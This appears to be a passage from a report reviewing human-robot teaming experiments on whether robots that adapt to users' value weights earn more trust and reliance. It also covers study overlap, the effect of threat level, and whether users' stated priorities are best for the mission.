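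| Willingness to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With no starting information, adapting to the user significantly raised trust, agreement and willingness to rely on the agent, and it reduced frustration. With a good starting estimate, adapting did not improve trust, and people were significantly less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

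The performance score combined the health and time left at the end of the mission, weighted by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand. It did not differ significantly between the agents in either experiment, although participants in the second felt they performed better with the adaptive learner. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* suggests this is probably because participants could see enough to decide for themselves, so they acted much the same whatever the agent recommended. The adaptive learner may then have earned trust largely by recommending what people were going to do anyway. The scouts act on their own estimate of the user's values, so matching those values could matter more to their results, but these experiments cannot show whether it does.

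Participants in the first experiment trusted the agents that never adapted, when their fixed weights were close to what most people wanted. Participants in the second experiment trusted even the adaptive learner less than that. The experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that sensible starting weights matter at least as much as the ability to adapt.

There is also less evidence that adapting helps than the number of papers suggests. The 24-person study in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* has exactly the same results as Bhat and Shi's second experiment. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with 12 students and were still collecting data, so those students may be among the 24.

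Simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* suggest that trust also depends on how dangerous the task is. A mismatch between the user's weights and the robot's reduced trust much more when 70% of sites held a threat than when 30% did. The simulated user could also lose trust in a robot with identical weights. When both gave almost all the weight to health and threats were rare, the robot kept recommending protection that turned out to be unnecessary, and the user judged each recommendation by its outcome.

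The researchers also question whether the user's priorities are always best for the task. A soldier in a hurry may want to skip the armoured robot when the commander and the soldier's family would not. Performance in these studies depended on each participant's stated weights, so a reckless participant could score well with a robot that matched those priorities. Researchers could rescore the same missions with weights set by experienced commanders to see whether the agent that matched its user still scores higher.
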